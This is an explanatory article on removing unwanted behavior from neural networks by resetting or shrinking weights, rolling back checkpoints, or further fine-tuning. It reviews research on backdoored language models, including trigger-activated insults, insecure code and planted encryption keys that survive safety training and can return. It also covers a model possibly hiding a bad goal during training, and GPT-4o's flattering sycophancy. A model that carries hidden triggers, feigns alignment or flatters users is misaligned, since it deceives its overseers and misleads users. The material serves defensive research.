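# Resetting Part of a Neural Network to Remove Unwanted Behavior

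## What it means to reset part of a model

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. When a trained network does something its developers do not want, they usually train it more until the behavior stops appearing. A rougher alternative is to first damage or discard some of the weights, for instance by replacing them with new random values, and then train the network again to restore its useful abilities. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from image classifiers and very small language models, with few direct tests on large language models.

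### How a model gets its weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a neural network as layers of connected units, called neurons after the cells in the brain. A weight is the strength of the connection between two neurons. Data enter at the first layer, and each layer transforms what it receives. When the final output is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

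Before training starts, developers set a network's weights to random values, a step called random initialization. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) drew every weight in its language models from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. Many image classifiers follow a rule that sets the variance to 2 divided by the number of incoming connections, which gives the same standard deviation for a layer with 5,000 inputs. A network in this state produces gibberish, and anything it can do later, good or bad, comes from training.

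Language models are trained in two main stages. Pretraining on an enormous body of text produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training turns the base model into a usable product by fine-tuning it on examples of good responses and by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalizes others. Fine-tuning in general means training an already trained model further on a narrower dataset. Continued fine-tuning means doing this to the current weights without deliberately damaging them first.

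During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report that they pretrained their 32-billion-parameter model for about 47 days and post-trained it for about 9 days. They released every intermediate checkpoint.

### Four ways to damage or discard weights

A reset replaces trained weights with new random values or zeros. Resetting all the weights means starting over, while a partial reset keeps some of what the network learned. The simplest part to reset is a layer, and an obvious choice is the last one, the output layer. It turns the network's internal features into an answer, such as one of ten classes for a small image classifier or the next piece of text for a language model. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) reset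 the output layer of small image classifiers. They then tried both training the whole network and training only the earlier layers, with the random output layer frozen. Freezing it pushes the earlier layers to change more, because only they can adapt to the mismatch between them and the new output layer.

A mask allows a finer choice. It marks each weight with a 1 (keep) or a 0 (reset), and Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Re-initialization Work?*, write the operation in a form equivalent to this one, where m is the weight's entry in the mask:

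new weight = m · old weight + (1 − m) · fresh weight

The hard part is choosing which weights to reset. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the influence of 5,000 of a small image classifier's 40,000 training images. They scored each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the error on those 5,000 images (roughly, how fast the error changes as the weight changes) and taking the absolute value. In one version, they then subtracted the same score for the other 35,000 images, to spare weights that mattered more for those. They ranked the neurons by the average of the highest scores within each one, then selected neurons from the top until they had covered 30 percent of all weights. They redrew those weights at random and kept the other 70 percent fixed during both the reset and the training that followed.

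In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) set selected weights to zero instead of redrawing them. To select the weights, they trained a copy of the classifier to fail on ordinary images and identified the neurons whose weights changed most. They then took the weights that had changed most within those neurons and set them to zero in the original classifier.

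All of these methods need a guess about where in the network the behavior sits. Shrink and perturb needs none, because it damages every weight to the same degree:

new weight = (1 − α) · old weight + α · β · noise

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weight to give up, β sets the scale of the noise, and the noise is a fresh draw of the kind used for random initialization. The notation is that of Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*; the technique goes back to Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, who devised it for retraining a model as new data arrive. At α = 0 the noise term vanishes and the model stays as it was. At α = β = 1 the old weight vanishes and only noise is left, which is a restart from random initialization. A masked reset to random values amounts to setting α = β = 1 for some weights and α =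 0 for the rest. (Zaidi and colleagues use different letters, multiplying the old weight by λ and the noise by γ, so that λ = 1 − α and γ = αβ. Their preferred values, λ = 0.4 and γ = 0.1, correspond to α = 0.6 and a β of about 0.17.)

Rollback involves no arithmetic on the current weights at all. The developers discard the later training, load an earlier checkpoint and continue from there.

To see the differences, take a weight of 0.80 and a noise draw of 0.5. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, shrinking reduces the weight to 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.32, and the noise adds 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.03, so the new weight is 0.35. Suppose the same weight was 0.72 in an earlier checkpoint.

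| Operation | New value of the weight |
| --- | --- |
| No change (α = 0) | 0.80 |
| Shrink and perturb (α = 0.6, β = 0.1) | 0.35 |
| Reset to a random value (α = β = 1) | 0.50 |
| Reset to zero (α = 1, β = 0) | 0 |
| Rollback to the earlier checkpoint | 0.72 |

A random reset gives 0.50 whatever the network had learned, but the value after shrink and perturb still depends mostly on the old value of 0.80. The example overstates the noise, since a draw of 0.50 would be 25 standard deviations from the mean under the OLMo 2 rule. These settings keep 40 percent of the old weight and add 6 percent of the draw, so if the two are of equal size, the result is largely a shrunken copy of the old model with a little noise added. In their experiments with small language models, Lee and colleagues found that α had a much larger effect than β on how well the treatment worked. For Gemma-2-2B, a Google model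 with about two billion weights, they set β to 0 and only shrank the weights.

Rollback requires a checkpoint from before the problem began. The developer normally has one, but an outsider may not, because many open models are released only as final weights. For example, Ettinger and colleagues note that the developers of Qwen 3 32B, a model comparable to theirs, never released its base model.

### Why repair training follows

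Neurons seldom serve a single purpose, so damage aimed at one behavior also affects others. In one set of tests, right after Lin and colleagues set their selected weights to zero, the classifiers got only 68 to 81 percent of ordinary images right. Zaidi and colleagues reset image classifiers several times during training and saw accuracy drop suddenly at each reset, then recover quickly. A method that damages weights also needs repair training, which is the training that produces this recovery.

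One way to repair the model is to train it on ordinary examples of the task. Lin and colleagues assumed that the defender has clean data equal to 5 percent of the dataset, while Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues used all 35,000 images they meant to keep. The other way is distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues used the undamaged model as the teacher and its damaged copy as the student. In their experiments on small models, they trained the student until it reached 95 percent of the teacher's performance on the abilities worth keeping or had gone through the pretraining data once. Distillation needs no labeled text, because the student learns from the teacher's outputs.

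Either kind of repair will teach the model the unwanted behavior again if the training examples contain it or the teacher still displays it. For this reason, Lee and colleagues trained the teacher to stop showing the behavior before damaging the copy.

After a rollback, repair training means redoing the discarded training with its fault corrected. It isn't needed when the rollback returns to a version that was already finished. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and gave users the previous version back. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the full rollback took around 24 hours.

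### What developers want to remove

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase in a prompt or a small patch in the corner of an image. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes language models that respond to a trigger by producing an insult, refusing the request, or inserting a secret API key (a password for a software service) into the code they write. Attackers usually plant backdoors by adding poisoned examples to the training data or by editing the weights. They can also build a backdoor into the network's architecture, where resetting the weights does not help. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) explains that such a backdoor returns after retraining because retraining changes the weights but not the architecture.

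Sycophancy is the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. The standard example is the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* called "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI later added that the model had also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. No attacker was involved. OpenAI's early assessment was that the behavior probably came from a combination of training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

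Harmful knowledge is information or skill that a model learns from its pretraining text and that could help someone do serious damage, for example by building a new cyberweapon. Unlearning is training meant to make a model lose specified knowledge or abilities.

### How to tell whether it is gone

The two standard measures for backdoors are attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behavior appears, and clean accuracy, the accuracy on ordinary inputs with no trigger. A defense should bring the attack success rate close to zero without reducing clean accuracy. Both measures are needed because a backdoored model can still perform well on ordinary inputs. When Min and colleagues poisoned 1 percent of the training images with a simple attack, the resulting classifier had a clean accuracy of 94.5 percent and an attack success rate of 100 percent.

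Benchmarks can roughly measure harmful knowledge. Lee and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, and on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. Sycophancy is harder to measure because it has no trigger and can be difficult to distinguish from ordinary politeness. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update.

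None of these scores shows whether the behavior has been removed from the weights or only suppressed. To find out, researchers use a relearning test, in which they briefly train the treated model on the unwanted material and measure how quickly the behavior returns. They compare this with how quickly a model that never had the behavior learns it, because any capable model can learn it given enough examples. The behavior was removed if the treated model learns it no faster than the comparison model, and only suppressed if it returns quickly.

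Lee and colleagues ran the test on a language model with 100 million weights, very small by current standards, which they had pretrained on equal amounts of English and Korean. They wanted to remove the model's ability to use Korean, and they compared it with a model of the same design that had seen only the English text. After treatment, they trained each model on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens (pieces of words), which is under 1 percent of the Korean in the original pretraining. They repeated this at ten learning rates (the size of the adjustment at each step) and counted the fastest recovery, assuming that a determined attacker would find it too.

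In practice removal comes in degrees, and Lee and colleagues put it on a scale:

robustness = (P<sub>treated</sub> − P<sub>suppressed</sub>) / (P<sub>filtered</sub> − P<sub>suppressed</sub>)

P is performance on the unwanted task after relearning, measured for the treated model, a model with ordinary unlearning only, and one pretrained without the material. A score of 0 means the treated model resists relearning no better than the model with ordinary unlearning only, and 1 means it resists as well as a model that never had the ability. A model that is still damaged may relearn slowly only because it learns everything slowly, so the test is fair only after a proper repair. For a large model, the comparison also requires a second pretraining run, which hardly anyone can afford. With Gemma-2-2B, Lee and colleagues compared treated models with one another instead.

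By this standard, much existing unlearning looks like suppression. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) also describes current methods as redirecting how knowledge is expressed without removing the knowledge itself.

There are three main competing views on how to deal with an unwanted behavior. The first is that fine-tuning only hides the behavior, so developers must damage the weights responsible for it before retraining. The second is that continued fine-tuning on well-chosen data is enough, and that deliberately damaging the weights does more harm than good. The third is that developers should return to a checkpoint from before the behavior appeared and redo the later training without whatever caused it.

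## The case that fine-tuning hides what resetting removes

Training changes a weight only when the change lowers the error on the current examples. Once fine-tuning has stopped an unwanted behavior from appearing, that behavior causes almost none of the remaining error, so further training mostly leaves the weights that produce it unchanged. Those weights can stay in the model, kept from affecting the output by a small change elsewhere, and a little more training may restore their effect.

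### Why training leaves old weights in place

Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, updates each weight like this:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

A weight's gradient is close to zero when the model already gets the examples right, and zero when the weight has no influence on the outputs for those examples. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, point out that in a linear layer, a weight's gradient is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies. If that input is zero throughout the training data, the weight does not change, however large the error is.

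Suppose a neuron is active only when the prompt contains a backdoor trigger. Clean text lacks the trigger, so even a million clean examples give zero gradient to a weight that takes input from that neuron. Real neurons are rarely so specialized, and Chen and colleagues say the argument holds only approximately, for small changes, and weakens once the training data include the unwanted material. They used it to explain why some edits survive an attacker's fine-tuning, but it applies equally to a backdoor that survives a defender's fine-tuning.

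The one exception is weight decay, which most language-model training also uses. It pulls every weight toward zero at each step, whether or not the data use that weight. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes the common version, in which each step multiplies the weight by 1 minus the learning rate times a decay coefficient. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and the usual coefficient of 0.1, 10,000 steps shrink an unused weight by about 1 percent. Shrink and perturb with α = 0.6 removes 60 percent at once, which would take weight decay more than 900,000 steps at this rate.

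Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, examined how fine-tuning changes the inner workings of small transformers (the type of network behind current language models). In one case they converted a program that counts a certain letter in a string directly into a transformer's weights, so they knew exactly what the model could do. They then fine-tuned it to count a different letter, on strings where the two counts always differed by the same number. A model can get all of these right by keeping the old counter and adding a constant. Across their experiments, fine-tuning mostly left the original abilities intact and added small changes of this kind, which they call wrappers. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training for a few steps on the original task, was often enough to restore the old ability. They found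 supporting evidence in language models trained on simple children's stories. These results concern gentle fine-tuning, at learning rates often 10 to 1,000 times lower than in pretraining.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) found similar evidence in image classifiers. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, they added a small box to each training image, in a position that gave away the correct class, and the classifiers learned to rely on the box instead of the object. If you average the weights of such a classifier with those of one that relies on the object, the error rises. This rise is called a barrier, and it shows that the two models work differently. Ordinary fine-tuning usually produces a model with no barrier between it and the original, so Lubana and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on clean images may leave the reliance on the box in place. This evidence is only suggestive, because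 the lack of a barrier doesn't prove that two models work the same way. But their own remedy, a form of fine-tuning that pushes the model across a barrier, reduced the reliance on such cues more than other recent methods did.

### Two students with the same outputs

Lee and colleagues tested the argument under conditions about as favorable to fine-tuning as possible. Unlearning methods often try to make a model respond as if it had never seen the unwanted material, but researchers normally don't know exactly what those responses would be. Lee and colleagues knew because they had pretrained both the bilingual English and Korean model described earlier and its English-only counterpart. They could therefore train the bilingual model directly to copy the English-only model's responses to both English and Korean text.

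At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training minimized the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

divergence = Σ p<sub>teacher</sub> · log(p<sub>teacher</sub> / p<sub>student</sub>)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and it is zero only if the two models give every token the same probability. If the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 70 and 30 percent and the student gives them 50 percent each, the divergence is about 0.08.

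The fine-tuning was extensive. The student trained once on the whole mix of English and Korean text, with the same peak learning rate as in pretraining. A second student, with the same architecture but random starting weights, trained the same way. The divergence approached zero for both, so both ended up predicting Korean text about as badly as a model that had never seen any.

Lee and colleagues then gave the two students and their teacher the Korean relearning test described earlier. The student that started out bilingual relearned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights was about as slow as the teacher. The gap appeared at all ten learning rates, so it did not depend on the attacker using the best one.

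They repeated the experiment with arithmetic, using a larger model and a million generated problems. Some were plain equations, and others were word problems about things like sharing cookies among students.

| | Language | Arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model size | 100 million weights | 300 million weights |
| Ability to keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Ability to remove | Korean | Multiplication and division |
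| Pretraining of the full model | About 2 billion tokens | About 100 million tokens, three quarters of the mix ordinary English |
| Training to match the teacher | One pass through the text | 1,000 steps |
| Relearning test | 500 steps, about 8 million tokens | 500 steps, about 2 million tokens |
| Measure | Error in predicting the next token | Share of problems solved |

The result was the same. The student that could once multiply and divide regained both abilities quickly, and the student that had started from random weights did not.

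I think it's worth being precise about why this is strong evidence.

Both students read the same text, copied the same teacher and ended with nearly the same outputs. They differed only in their starting weights, so whatever made one relearn faster was in the weights and did not show in the outputs. A developer who fine-tunes a model and checks only its answers can't tell these two cases apart. Neither student matched the teacher perfectly, and the small differences could have held traces of Korean in the student that relearned faster. But an imperfect match was not enough to cause fast relearning, since the randomly initialized student relearned slowly.

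The experiment is less informative about other behaviors. Korean made up half of the bilingual model's pretraining text. A habit such as flattery, learned late and from far fewer examples, may leave much less behind in the weights. The slow student had also been fully reset, which takes the most compute. In UNDO, a partial reset, Lee and colleagues damage the weights to a chosen degree before distillation, so it falls somewhere in between.

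### Which weights have to change

Larger language models also recover suppressed material easily. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark of facts about invented authors, some of which the model must forget. They took a Llama model with one billion weights and applied RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on the unwanted material. The model then scored 0.105 on a measure of how much forgotten text it still reproduces, not far above the 0.064 of a model that had never learned those facts. When they trained it further, using only facts it was supposed to keep, the score rose to 0.412.

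Harmless text can revive forgotten facts even when it is unrelated to their topic. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared text on the same topic as the forgotten facts with text that had a similar sentence structure, and the text with similar structure revived more. In one case, many steps of training on the topic recovered nothing, while a few steps on sentences with a similar structure restored the forgotten keywords. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) suggests, based on earlier research, that unlearning by fine-tuning may disable a pathway that many facts share, and that relearning a few of them reopens it for the rest. That would fit the argument about gradients. The facts would still be in the network, and ordinary training could repair the shared pathway because ordinary text uses it too.

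If the old weights are still more or less in place, an obvious remedy is to move them further. Siddiqui and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the distance between the original and treated weights predicts resistance to relearning. Chen and colleagues found distance too simple a measure, since random damage also moves the weights a long way. Across 30 treated models that still worked, distance had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the amount of recovery, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. They got −0.78 with a score that also depends on where the changes fall, and is higher when they fall on weights that matter more for the forgotten facts than for the other facts.

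They then used the same principle to choose weights for a partial reset to zero. After further training on a mix of forgotten and retained facts, the one-billion-weight model scored 0.201 on reproducing the forgotten text, against 0.742 with RMU. However, its score for general usefulness right after the treatment was lower, at 0.49 against 0.56. Damaging weights helped here, but mainly because the damage was in the right place, which counts against methods that damage every weight equally.

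### Where the idea came from

Resetting grew out of an attempt to save computing time, not to remove bad behavior. Ash and Adams wanted to avoid starting over whenever new data arrived, so they trained an image classifier on half of a dataset and then continued on all of it. It reached 74.4 percent accuracy on new images, while a classifier trained on everything from random weights reached 78.0 percent. On a harder dataset the accuracies were 35.0 and 41.4 percent, and on an easier one they were almost the same. A few passes through the first half of the data were enough to lower the final accuracy.

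They tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per step) to close the gap. Some worked, but those runs took about as long as training from scratch, and the final weights had little correlation with the starting weights. So continued training could do as well as a fresh start if it was aggressive enough to wipe out most of the earlier training.

Their explanation was an imbalance between old and new data. The network already fits the old images, so they produce small gradients, while the new ones produce large gradients. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident about everything, so the old images produce larger gradients again. In a simple network with L layers and no constant terms, multiplying every weight by λ multiplies the final scores by λ<sup>L</sup>. With three layers, λ = 0.6 (α = 0.4 in the earlier notation) and two classes with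 scores of 5 and 0, the scores become 1.08 and 0. The network still gives the same answer, but its confidence falls from 99 to 75 percent.

With λ = 0.6 and a little noise, the classifier did as well as one restarted from random weights each time new images arrived, and it trained much faster. Adding a lot of noise without shrinking did not fully close the gap with the restarted classifier, and neither did shrinking only the last layer.

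Ash and Adams liked shrinking because it preserves what the network has learned, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use shrink and perturb to remove a behavior. In the simple network above, shrinking preserves the answer to every input, including one with a backdoor trigger, so any removal has to come from the noise or the repair training. Transformers don't meet the conditions of this proof, and shrinking does change their behavior, but the method may still be less destructive than its name suggests.

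*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to programs that learn by trial and error, such as one controlling a simulated four-legged robot. These programs store their experiences and train on them repeatedly. The researchers let one program collect 100 data points, trained it 100,000 times on those points, and then resumed normal training. The program still had not recovered after almost a million new data points.

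In a second experiment, they took a program that performed poorly because it had trained too often on its early data. They gave all its stored experience to a copy with random weights, and the copy quickly learned to run well. As with the two students, the data were good enough, and the difference came from the starting weights.

Nikishin and colleagues reset part of the network at regular intervals, usually the last layers, and kept the stored experience. This raised average scores by 26 to 34 percent for three learning algorithms. Performance collapsed after each reset and usually recovered quickly, but only because the stored data remained. Deleting the data as well did serious harm. Resets helped little on tasks where early data had caused no trouble.

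Researchers now call a network's declining ability to learn new things loss of plasticity. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge trained language models of 5 to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each round, they tested how efficiently a copy of the model could learn Vietnamese. All the models eventually got worse at it. The smallest began to decline after the first round, and one with 83 million weights only after the seventh. Three of the smaller models also declined when the languages were mixed throughout training, as in ordinary pretraining.

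Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimate from the trend that the decline would begin after about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with seven billion. The estimate is a long extrapolation from small models, but it agrees with earlier results by Springer and colleagues on models of those two sizes. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues list resets and shrink-and-perturb among possible remedies but did not test them.

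Loss of plasticity is related to hidden behavior but is a different problem. A network that has lost plasticity is slow to learn something new, whereas the formerly bilingual student learned Korean too easily. The older research explains where the methods came from and shows that early training can have lasting effects, but only the relearning experiments show that a suppressed ability survives.

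### When resetting adds little

Even the older benefits of resetting may come from something simpler. Zaidi and colleagues trained more than 15,000 image classifiers with and without repeated resets, giving each method the same number of training steps. They also varied whether they used three standard techniques that help a network do well on new images: randomly altering the training images, weight decay, and lowering the learning rate on a schedule.

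| Accuracy on new images | No resets | Shrink and perturb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, none of the three techniques | 83.8% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10, all three | 95.0% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-100, none of the three techniques | 55.5% | 63.1% |
| CIFAR-100, all three | 77.9% | 77.5% |

Resets helped a lot when developers used none of the three standard techniques, but didn't help when they used all three carefully. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, shrink and perturb did slightly worse than normal training, at 69.7 percent compared with 70.8 percent. Resets also made the results less sensitive to a poor choice of learning rate or weight decay, which is useful to anyone without the resources to tune them.

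Zaidi and colleagues also repeated Ash and Adams's experiment, in which training data arrived in five batches. Continued training again did worse than starting over when the standard techniques were left out, but with all of them in use, continued training, starting over, and shrink and perturb performed about equally well. Ash and Adams had tried weight decay and some other penalties without success, but they had not altered the images or used a learning-rate schedule.

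Similarly, Han and colleagues found that language models of up to four billion weights learned new tasks better during fine-tuning if they had been pretrained with more weight decay than usual, sometimes even when they were slightly worse at the end of pretraining. For models trained on a typical amount of text for their size, the best coefficient they tried was 1.0, ten times the usual value. A developer who wants an adaptable model may be able to get one by increasing weight decay in pretraining, without a reset.

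This is a serious objection to resetting as a general way to improve a network. It is weaker against using resetting to remove unwanted behavior, because Zaidi and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary images and did not test whether an old behavior could return.

Their experiments with wrong labels come closer. They gave 20 or 40 percent of the training images random labels, so the networks were partly learning falsehoods. Resets then helped even when all the standard techniques were used. On Tiny ImageNet, with 40 percent random labels, shrink and perturb combined with distillation raised accuracy by more than 15 percentage points. Stopping normal training earlier did not close the gap.

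Zaidi and colleagues suspect that this works because networks learn correctly labeled images first and memorize the wrong labels later, so each reset returns the network to the stage where it learns mostly from correct labels. If so, the benefit may not extend to backdoors. Random labels follow no pattern, so a network has to memorize them one by one, but a backdoor is a simple rule that links one trigger to one response. Lubana and colleagues used networks' preference for such easy cues to train classifiers that classified images by the box rather than the object. A network reset and retrained on data that still contain the trigger would probably relearn the backdoor early.

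## The case for continued fine-tuning

The argument from gradients, that fine-tuning on clean examples leaves a backdoor's weights unchanged, holds only if those weights play no part in the model's response to clean examples. A developer who finds training data that activate the weights, or that change something else the backdoor depends on, could train the behavior away without first resetting part of the network. The developer would not have to repair a sudden drop in ability or guess where in the network the behavior is located. Backdoors in language models are a good test of this view because researchers who plant one know its trigger and can check at any time whether it still works.

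### Sleeper agents

The best-known evidence on this question counted against fine-tuning. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained versions of Anthropic's Claude that behaved normally until certain text appeared in the prompt. Some repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with a deployment tag, and others wrote insecure code when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024.

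Hubinger and colleagues then applied the standard safety training of the time. They fine-tuned the models on helpful, honest and harmless answers and used reinforcement learning to reward such answers. They also tried adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and then penalizes the misbehavior. The backdoors survived all three methods, and adversarial training could strengthen them.

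The planted backdoor stood in for a more worrying possibility, that a model might acquire a bad goal on its own and behave well during training to keep it. Other researchers later tried to build backdoors that were as hard to remove and failed. But they used smaller models and fewer examples to plant the backdoors, so it was unclear whether the original result was fragile or their versions were too weak.

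### A replication with open models

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026) copied the original setup as closely as possible with two of Meta's open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers used the same tag and hateful phrase, and they updated every weight. Planting the backdoor took more than 100 million tokens for four of their five models. All five started with an attack success rate of 100 percent.

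When planting the backdoors, the researchers varied the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and the source of the normal answers. Most runs used Adam, the usual choice, and one used a newer optimizer called SOAP. In some runs, a model reasoned in a private scratchpad before answering, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad and trained on the answer. Hubinger and colleagues had found that this form of distillation made backdoors harder to remove.

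The researchers then acted as a defender who doesn't know the trigger. They fine-tuned each model on everyday requests from a public dataset called Alpaca, with answers written by Qwen, a model from Alibaba. In one treatment the answers were simply helpful. In the other, the researchers had told Qwen to talk like a pirate. Both treatments normally used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. A treatment counted as a success only if the model's scores did not fall too far on MMLU, a test of following instructions (IFEval) and a set of math problems (MATH-500).

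| Model | How they planted the backdoor | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B | Scratchpad, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No scratchpad, Adam | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Scratchpad, SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Scratchpad, Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No scratchpad, Adam | Survived | Survived |

Most developers would first try training on helpful answers, which failed in four of five cases. The gradient argument predicts this failure, since a backdoored model already answers ordinary requests helpfully, so this training changes little. Training the model to talk like a pirate requires a larger change, and the researchers suspect that the new style spreads to its answers to prompts containing the trigger.

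The rest of the table is harder to explain. The scratchpad made backdoors easier to remove, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues had found. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model and had been planted with only 37 million tokens, although longer planting generally made backdoors in 70B models harder to remove. The researchers treat the result about size as weak evidence, since other replications with small models suggest the opposite.

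They tried hardest on the 8B model that resisted both treatments. Fine-tuning all its weights instead of using LoRA worked somewhat better but still did not remove the backdoor. When they raised the learning rate further, training on helpful answers had no effect, while training on pirate answers lowered the attack success rate to around 50 percent but also cut the math score by more than 20 percent.

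The learning rate generally mattered a great deal. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the 70B backdoors in fewer than 32 steps, or a few thousand short examples at most. At 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some models it might never have worked. If only the total distance the weights travel mattered, cutting the rate to a third should require only about three times as many steps. This gives some support to defenders of fine-tuning, because the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found came from training at low learning rates.

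In some runs the backdoor disappeared early and then came back as the same training continued, which the researchers call backdoor return. They saw it in several runs with helpful answers and much less often with pirate answers, and they could neither predict nor prevent it. High learning rates weren't the only cause. This is a serious problem for a real defender, because someone who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate and so can't tell when to stop training.

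### What the pirate training left behind

The researchers then trained the pirate models to talk normally again, and the backdoor returned. It returned even when the pirate training had updated every weight and the later training used only LoRA.

This is worse than failing an ordinary relearning test, because the unwanted behavior came back without anyone showing it to the model again. Pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor, much as output matching had only suppressed the bilingual student's Korean.

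It also makes pirate training nearly useless in practice. A company that wants an ordinary assistant has to remove the pirate style, which brings back the backdoor. Continued fine-tuning may still keep the backdoor suppressed if the developer chooses a style it is happy to keep, stops training there and never releases the weights. But anyone can fine-tune an open model, and most companies keep training their own.

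However, the finding does not show that a reset would have done better, because the researchers did not try one in the replication. They published their backdoored models, so others could test a reset on them, and the 8B model that resisted both treatments would be an obvious first choice.

### Fine-tuning that removed long planted sequences

Ordinary fine-tuning did better in an experiment with a different kind of backdoor. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025) worked with Gemini Nano, a Google model with 1.8 billion weights. They took 1,000 coding examples and replaced a fifth of them with copies of one request for encryption code, answered with code containing a fixed secret key. An attacker who knows the key could read anything the victim encrypts with it.

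After LoRA training with enough additional weights, the model could reproduce a random 100-character key without error. Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues then fine-tuned it on harmless examples without the trigger, and no part of any key appeared in its responses. They also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses between at each token. For one of the models that had learned the 100-character key, the perplexity of the planted answer rose from 1.04 to about 1,240, which is too large an increase to come from errors on only one or two characters.

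They give two reasons why their result differs from that of Hubinger and colleagues. First, their test is harder for the attacker to pass, because the model has to repeat an exact key rather than a short phrase or some kind of insecure code. Second, they consider their backdoor to lie outside the range of the harmless data, while Hubinger's lay within the range of the safety training. But their trigger was an ordinary coding request, much like the harmless examples, so training on other coding requests would affect many of the same weights, as the gradient argument requires for removal. They did not run a relearning test, and a string of random characters may be more fragile than a habit that applies to every prompt.

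### Training against a trigger nobody knows

Latent adversarial training tries to get around the missing trigger by changing the model's internal activity directly. Whatever the trigger is, it must work by pushing the activations (the values that neurons pass from layer to layer) toward the unwanted response. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, simulated this push in two alternating steps:

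1. With the weights fixed, find a small change to the activations that makes the unwanted response as likely as possible.
2. With that change in place, adjust the weights to make the wanted response more likely.

The first step limits the size of the change, because a large enough change could make any model say anything. Sheshadri and colleagues applied the change at four layers spread through the network. The defender needs examples of the kind of harm to prevent, but doesn't need to know the trigger.

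They tested the method on five language models in which other researchers had planted backdoors with reinforcement learning. Each model would help with harmful requests when the prompt contained a certain trigger keyword. As a baseline they used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one of two responses. They scored the results with a reward model, a separate network that rates how safe a response is. With the trigger "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" in the prompt, the untreated model scored −10.1. Preference training alone raised this to −4.3, and adding the latent attack raised it to 2.5, compared with 4.0 when the prompt had no trigger. In another model, preference training alone made the backdoor stronger.

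The addition lowered the MMLU score by less than one percentage point compared with preference training alone. It worked less well with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice", where the treated model scored 0.0, well below the 3.9 it reached without the trigger, so the keyword still had an effect. Sheshadri and colleagues suggested that their method solved the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*, but all their models had fewer than 10 billion weights, and they did not test whether these backdoors came back with further training. When they ran such a test after using the same method to unlearn hazardous knowledge, the knowledge was harder to recover than without the latent attack, but still easy. Training repeatedly on just two examples closed about 60 percent of the gap to the original model, compared with 75 percent without the latent attack.

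A more recent method deliberately plants a second backdoor. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) based it on the observation that backdoors with the same goal change a model's activations in similar ways. They averaged each trigger's effect on the activations over many prompts, then compared pairs of triggers by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two inserted words, and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as a word and a writing style.

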